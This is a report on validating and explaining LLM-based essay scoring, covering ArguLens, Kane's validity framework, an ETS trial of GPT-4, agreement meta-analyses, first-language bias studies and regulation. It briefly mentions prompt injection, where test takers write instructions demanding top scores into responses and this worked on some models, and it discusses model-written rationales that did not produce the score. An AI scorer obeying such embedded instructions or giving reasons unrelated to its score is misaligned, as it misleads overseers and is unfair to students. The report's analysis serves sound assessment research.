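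Subtraits cover more of what makes a story good than a list of statements could, but they are harder to verify. To check a score of 2 for narrative techniques, a reviewer has to make almost the same kind of judgment as for the whole story. The method's QWK was also about 0.09 lower than that of Pearson's opaque scorers, which averaged 0.91 on these items. GPT-4o mini returned no usable scores for about 2% of the responses, because of malformed output or content filters. An operational program would need people to score those responses.

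### Argument labels in ArguLens

In *ArguLens*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to classify each sentence of a persuasive essay as a claim, data (evidence for a claim), a counterclaim or a rebuttal. The software turns these labels into seven features, such as the number of claims, and adds 24 measures of length, vocabulary and sentence structure. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, then predicts a score from 1 to 6.

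In ArguLens, a reviewer can correct a sentence's label, but nobody could follow the trees by hand. Explaining its scores therefore still takes a method such as SHAP, because its grounded argument features don't feed into a traceable rule.

The scorer's average QWK was 0.813 on essays answering questions that were not in its training data. But the researchers used human labels for the sentences in that test, so the result does not show how accurate the complete system is. The Qwen model classifies 82.6% of sentences correctly, but about half of its counterclaim labels are wrong. One feature records whether an essay contains both a counterclaim and a rebuttal, and a single wrong label can change it.

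Measures of length and vocabulary reached a QWK of 0.750 on their own, and adding the argument features raised it by only 0.055, even with human labels. Most of the agreement therefore came from features that do not describe the argument. The labels also cover only part of the construct, since they record whether an essay has a rebuttal but not whether the rebuttal is good. This approach also requires a large collection of essays in which people have already marked the parts of each argument.

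A program that needs higher agreement can report an opaque model's score, compare it with the score from an inspectable scorer, and send large disagreements to human raters. Displaying the inspectable scorer's explanation beside the opaque model's score would be unfaithful even when the two scores matched, because the explanation describes how a different model reached its score.

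## Assembling the evidence for a validity argument

A scorer with readable steps can still produce scores that are unfit for use. Its rule may miss part of the construct, its accuracy may vary from item to item, or a school may base a decision on scores that are too imprecise to support it. A validity argument must address all these possibilities, and explanations supply only some of the evidence it needs.

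### Claims, inferences and rebuttals

Validity arguments are usually built using an approach from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. A testing program sets out every assumption it makes in moving from a student's response to a decision, then looks for evidence for and against each one. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024), Kane holds that people who use standardized test scores make at least three inferences: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. Chapelle and colleagues added domain definition, explanation and utilization in 2008, when they applied the approach to the TOEFL. The table applies all six inferences to the panda item, using invented entries. Backing is evidence for an assumption, and a rebuttal is a finding that would undermine it.

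| Inference | Assumption | Backing | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The item calls for a skill that matters outside the test | Science teachers confirm that students need to compare animals on relevant points | Students can answer by copying the reading |
| Scoring | The score reflects the quality of the response | The scorer agrees with trained raters | An empty sentence raises the score |
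| Generalization | The student would do about as well on similar items | Scores on several comparison items rise and fall together | Students' ranking changes with the choice of animals |
| Explanation | The ability to compare accounts for the score | Removing a comparison lowers the score | Length predicts the score just as well |
| Extrapolation | The score indicates what the student can do elsewhere | High scorers also write better comparisons in lab reports | High scorers do no better in class |
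| Utilization | Using the score does more good than harm | Districts use the results to improve teaching | Teachers drill students in closing sentences |

The inferences depend on one another. Burstein and LaFlair point out that if a scoring system is biased against a group, the argument fails even if the evidence for the other inferences is good.

A rebuttal can undermine one use of a score but not another. Suppose an empty closing sentence raises 13% of scores by a point, and half the students in one district add such a sentence but only a tenth in another do. The padding then creates a difference of about 0.05 points (0.13 × 0.4) between the districts' average scores. That may be tolerable in a district report, but the effect of padding is much harder to defend if one student repeats a grade while a classmate with an equally good answer passes because of the extra point.

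A program also has to decide how its scores are meant to relate to human ratings. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, lists four possibilities from earlier work by a different Williamson. An automated score can predict the score a person would have given, complement human ratings by covering other parts of the construct, replicate them, including their faults, or improve on them. A program whose only evidence is agreement with raters can claim only prediction, which leaves open how the scorer arrives at its score. Agreement can't establish improvement, because a scorer that is better than the raters would disagree with them whenever they were wrong. A program that claims improvement therefore has the greatest need for evidence about which features of a response change the score.

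### The five kinds of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, recommends five kinds of evidence:

- **Test content:** whether the items and rubric cover the construct.
- **Response processes:** whether students use the intended skill when they answer.
- **Internal structure:** whether parts of the test relate to each other as the construct implies.
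- **Relations to other variables:** whether scores correlate as expected with grades or other tests.
- **Consequences:** what happens when people use the scores.

Williamson's January 2026 paper still uses the 2014 edition. According to Casabianca and colleagues, that edition addresses automated scoring only three times, so it gives LLM developers little specific guidance. They extend "response processes" to include what the rater or scoring program does with the response, and most explanations belong under this heading. They also add fairness as a separate heading.

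For prompted scorers, they recommend several further kinds of evidence. The table summarizes the main ones and the difficulty with each.

| Evidence | What the program should have | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Written reasons and results from trials of several models | The provider may retire the chosen model |
| Prompt records | The exact wording, alternatives tried, examples and any fine-tuning | New wording can change the scores, so the program has to collect some evidence again |
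| Reproducibility | Scores for the same responses over time, and the effect of any variation on reported scores | Stable scores can be wrong every time |
| Expert review of reasoning | A comparison of the model's reasons with the construct and with experts' own notes | The reasons may not have produced the score |
| Saliency by subgroup | Attributions for responses from different groups of students | Groups may differ in how they write, so their attributions can differ even if the scoring is fair |
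| Background on the model | A report on its training data and published fairness results | Providers disclose little about training data |

The list is long because a prompted scorer is not fitted to human ratings. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want developers to compare its scores with a large enough sample of good human ratings, before and after it goes into use. Those ratings need their own validity argument, because if the raters overlooked a legitimate way of comparing the animals, a scorer that agreed perfectly with them would overlook it too.

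Assembling this evidence takes time and money. Casabianca and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf LLM may be less cost-effective than testing programs hope, because experts still have to review responses, reasons and attributions.

### The claim each method can support

The explainability methods support different claims, and different findings would defeat them.

| Method | Claim it can support | Kind of evidence | What would defeat it |
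|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt records | The instructions cover the construct and exclude irrelevant qualities | Test content | Paired tests show that the model does not follow the instructions |
| Rationales | The stated reasons are true of the response and fit the rubric | Response processes, but only if changing the reasons changes the score | The score stays the same when the cited evidence disappears |
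| Attributions | Text that the rubric credits affects the score more than other text | Response processes | Deleting random text has about the same effect |
| Surrogates | Across many responses, scores depend mainly on relevant features | Response processes | Word count alone predicts the scores almost as well |
| Internal audits | The model keeps the rubric's criteria separate when it scores | Internal structure | Steering toward one criterion raises the scores for the others equally |
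| Inspectable designs | The score follows from named evidence by a stated rule | Test content and response processes | The labels are wrong, or the list omits valid evidence |

Other classifications are possible. For example, Casabianca and colleagues put prompt records under internal structure, but a prompt mainly shows what the developers told the model to measure.

The methods can also contradict each other. Suppose that the panda prompt tells the model to ignore length, the rationales never mention it, and a surrogate depends heavily on word count. None of the three establishes whether length affects the model's scores. A paired test should count most here because it changes the length while keeping the comparisons the same.

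Even a program with good results from all six methods would have no evidence about relations to other variables or consequences. The results would not show whether students who do well on the panda item can compare animals in a lab report, or whether teachers have started to drill students in what raises their scores. Evidence for one type of score may also fail to support another. Huang and colleagues found some criteria hard to steer separately, which would be a serious problem for a program that reports trait scores but a smaller one for a program that reports only a total.

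### The ETS trial of GPT-4

Casabianca and colleagues applied their framework to an early version of GPT-4. The model scored essays from the GRE, for applicants to graduate school, Praxis Core, for people entering teacher training, and the TOEFL. It was given the question and the rubric but no scored examples, and the temperature was 0. Trained raters and e-rater had already scored the essays. The table gives the QWK for each pair of scores.

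| Test | Responses | GPT-4 and raters | e-rater and raters | e-rater and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

E-rater agreed with the raters better than GPT-4 did on all three tests, though the TOEFL difference could be due to chance. E-rater had an advantage because ETS had fitted it to human ratings. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was one point higher than the raters' score for essays they had given a 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower for essays they had given a 6.

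How closely GPT-4 agreed with human raters depended on the test. On 123 TOEFL essays with a second human rating, GPT-4's scores correlated with that rating at 0.79, compared with 0.70 between the two human ratings. The average of GPT-4's and e-rater's scores correlated with the second rating at 0.84. On 269 Praxis essays, however, GPT-4's correlation with the second rating was 0.53, compared with 0.94 between the human ratings. The TOEFL results alone are therefore not enough to justify replacing the raters. Casabianca and colleagues also caution that the high correlations do not show that GPT-4 agreed with the raters for appropriate reasons.

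GPT-4 gave three short reasons for each score. Content experts judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed, which Casabianca and colleagues treat as some evidence that the scoring process was appropriate. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the prompt told GPT-4 to output the score first, so the reasons cannot have influenced the score. The 65% figure is more useful for judging whether the reasons could help human raters, which was the purpose of the larger study that included this trial.

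The prompt also shows why reviewers should read prompt records. Besides the rubric, it included an instruction to give a 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. An irritating opinion might frustrate a teacher as easily as poor writing, so the instruction could introduce construct-irrelevant variance. The researchers did not analyze how GPT-4 treated such answers, and QWK would not reveal a few unfair zeros.

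Casabianca and colleagues found many gaps when they filled in their own table of evidence. They had not tried any other LLM, rescored the essays later or applied any explainability method. They also had too few essays to compare groups of test takers, and no correlations with the multiple-choice sections of the tests.

They also did not try to detect prompt injection, in which a test taker writes instructions to the scorer into the response, such as a demand for the highest score. They saw no need because people and e-rater had always scored these tests, but a program that switched to an LLM would lose that protection. In their experiments, prompt injection worked on some models.

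Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to support reporting GPT-4's scores unless a program combined them with e-rater scores, human ratings or both. The agreement figures are now out of date, but a developer who tests a current model and reports only QWK still leaves most of the same gaps in the evidence.

### Agreement evidence from other studies

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) gives several reasons why a program shouldn't rely on published agreement figures for similar items. The study combines 890 results from research on the ten ASAP-SAS items, the short-answer items that Kim and colleagues used to test AnalyticScore.

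Agreement between LLMs and human raters was lower on reading items than on science items in every version of Hardy's analysis. Items on which human raters agreed closely were not reliably easier for LLMs to score, though ten items are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, a program can't assume that an LLM will score an item well because its human raters do.

Hardy also reports that decoder models, which generate text one token at a time as GPT does, fell short of encoder models such as BERT by 0.37. An encoder reads the words on both sides of each token. The figure overstates the gap in QWK because of how Hardy converted it. The analysis used a transformed version of QWK:

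z = ½ × ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

The estimated gap between encoders and decoders was 0.39 on the z scale. An encoder with a QWK of 0.78 has a z of about 1.05. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66, which corresponds to a QWK of about 0.58, so the gap in QWK is 0.20. Converting 0.39 directly gives 0.37, which is not the difference between the two QWK values. In another version of the analysis, the gap was smaller and could have been zero. Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of these effects. Even the direction may partly reflect training, since encoders need scored responses to learn from and many decoders were only prompted.

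Selective reporting may make the published figures too favorable. Hardy found that almost all other papers on these items omitted QWK or did not report it for all ten, and suspects that researchers were hiding poor results. Whatever the reason, a program needs human ratings for its own items. Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, recommend checking an automated grader on every new exam, though they admit that this removes much of the benefit of automation.

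Averaging several scores for each response can reduce random variation, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) collected more than 100,000 scores from LLMs and found that the models needed fewer than two scores per essay to exceed a reliability of 0.80. They were still less accurate than a second trained rater on three of four scoring instruments from ASAP, a public collection of American school essays, and on ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam.

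### Fairness between groups

A fairness check usually begins with the difference between the average LLM score and the average human score in each group. If an LLM scores native speakers 0.1 points higher than raters do and English learners 0.2 points lower, it puts the groups 0.3 points further apart than the raters did, even if overall agreement is high. A difference of zero would not prove the scores were fair, because a model fine-tuned on biased ratings could reproduce the bias exactly.

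*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of writers' first languages. It used Gemma 3, a Google model with downloadable weights, fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays, to score 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give human ratings only as low, medium or high. Gemma's band matched the raters' for 77.8% of essays (QWK 0.702), and its accuracy hardly varied among the eight essay questions.

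Within each band, however, Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The average gap was 0.33 points in the medium band, 0.30 in the high band and 0.21 in the low band. Gemma placed 85.6% of the high-rated essays by German speakers in the high band, but 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. The fine-tuning data do not explain this. They included similar numbers of essays by Korean and Spanish speakers, yet Gemma scored the Korean speakers below the average for their band and the Spanish speakers above it.

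The gap could be bias, but it could also reflect differences in quality that the bands hide. The medium band covers scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. The example below uses invented shares of essays at each score:

| Group | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European languages | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.15 |
| East Asian languages | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.85 |

A perfectly accurate scorer would produce a gap of 0.30 here, close to the one Gayed observed. Such a pattern is plausible because raters put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. A group with better essays overall will probably have more essays near the top of each band. The similar gaps across all three bands therefore don't favor bias over this explanation. Gayed acknowledges that the study cannot separate the two explanations. The original half-point ratings or a second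 set of human ratings could help separate them.

Two other findings show why fairness checks need enough data and a way to trace the cause of score differences. Hardy submitted the same third-grade essay to ChatGPT twice. It scored 1 out of 2 when the writer was described as White and 0 when the writer was described as Black, but one pair of scores is not enough to distinguish racial bias from random variation. Johnson and Zhang's 2024 study of GPT-4o, as Williamson describes it, found scoring differences between racial and ethnic groups. The model predicted writers' race or ethnicity from their essays better than it predicted their scores, but the researchers could not determine which aspects of the essays were responsible.

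Explanations can help find such a cause. Suppose that attributions show a scorer lowering scores for missing articles ("panda eats bamboo"), an error common among speakers of languages without articles. The rubric for the panda item ignores grammar, so the penalty is construct-irrelevant and should be removed. On the TOEFL, grammar is part of the construct, so a penalty may be legitimate, but it could still be larger than what qualified raters would deduct for the same errors. One way to check is to correct the articles in copies of real essays and have both the model and the raters score the two versions, unlabeled. If correction raised the model's scores by 0.5 points and the raters' by 0.2, the model would be giving articles too much weight.

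A faithful explanation cannot replace evidence about agreement or fairness. It can show that missing articles lowered a score, but not how often this happens, which students it affects or whether good raters would do the same. Agreement and subgroup statistics can answer those questions, but they cannot show what in the responses caused a difference.

### How much explanation is enough

Some measurement researchers want to relax the demand for full transparency. Williamson reports that Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that programs accept an automated scorer if it is at least as accurate as human raters and if "significant portions" of its features are explainable and relevant to the construct. This standard is attractive because some LLM scorers might meet it. Williamson notes that researchers would still have to agree on what counts as significant or explainable, and suggests measuring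 the share of variation in scores that explainable features account for.

A surrogate's R² is one way to estimate that share, but a high value would not be enough. The random forests that closely imitated DeBERTa's scores relied heavily on the number of sentences, a feature that is easy to understand but a poor measure of writing. A program would need to show how much of the variation comes from features that are both understandable and relevant, and reviewers may disagree about which features qualify.

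Others object, as Zerilli and colleagues did in 2019, that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people, whose reasoning is also opaque. Williamson contrasts this argument with a reply by Maclure, who argues that judges are fallible but courts have procedures designed to limit the effects of one person's bias. Morley and Walland defend examiners on the same grounds in their 2025 analysis for Cambridge, which runs school exams. Maclure's reply is a convincing defense of human marking systems. It also suggests that an LLM scorer would need regular checks, someone responsible for the results, and a workable appeals process to earn similar trust. None of these requires a complete explanation of the model, though an appeal is hard to decide without some reliable account of the score.

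### What regulators require

In England, an LLM would not be allowed to mark exams alone even if its explanations were perfectly faithful. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) states that using AI as the sole marker does not comply with current rules, which require human judgment. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes an LLM.

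Explanations do matter for Ofqual's other concerns. Students can challenge their marks, and Ofqual warns that this becomes harder if the reasons for a mark are unreliable or unavailable. Its rules also require marking to take account of all admissible evidence. Williamson points out that without further investigation, nobody could tell whether an AI system had based a score on only the first half of a response. Developers could check this for the panda item with a paired test, moving the sentence about the python from the beginning of the response to the end and seeing whether it still earned credit.

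Ofqual considers AI promising for checking human marking and for training new markers. Williamson describes one arrangement in which an AI system and a person mark independently and a reviewer examines large discrepancies. This avoids the risk that a marker who sees the AI's score first will just accept it. If AI marked the responses and people checked only a sample, an explanation could reduce the re-marking needed after an error. For example, if checkers traced a wrong score to a misspelling of "python", the testing program could re-mark only the responses with that misspelling. Without a satisfactory explanation, it might have to re-mark every response.

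Professional guidelines are less strict about who does the marking. Under the 2025 guidelines from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, which Williamson reproduces, programs should justify automated scoring, document how the system relates to the construct, and use clear criteria to evaluate validity, reliability and fairness. They should also use "transparent, ethical, and bias-free methods" that internal and external experts can explain and evaluate. No program can prove that a method is free of bias, so a reviewer should ask which groups the program tested and which kinds of bias it looked for.

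The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in education (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

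The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether a convincing rationale that had no influence on the score would meet that requirement.
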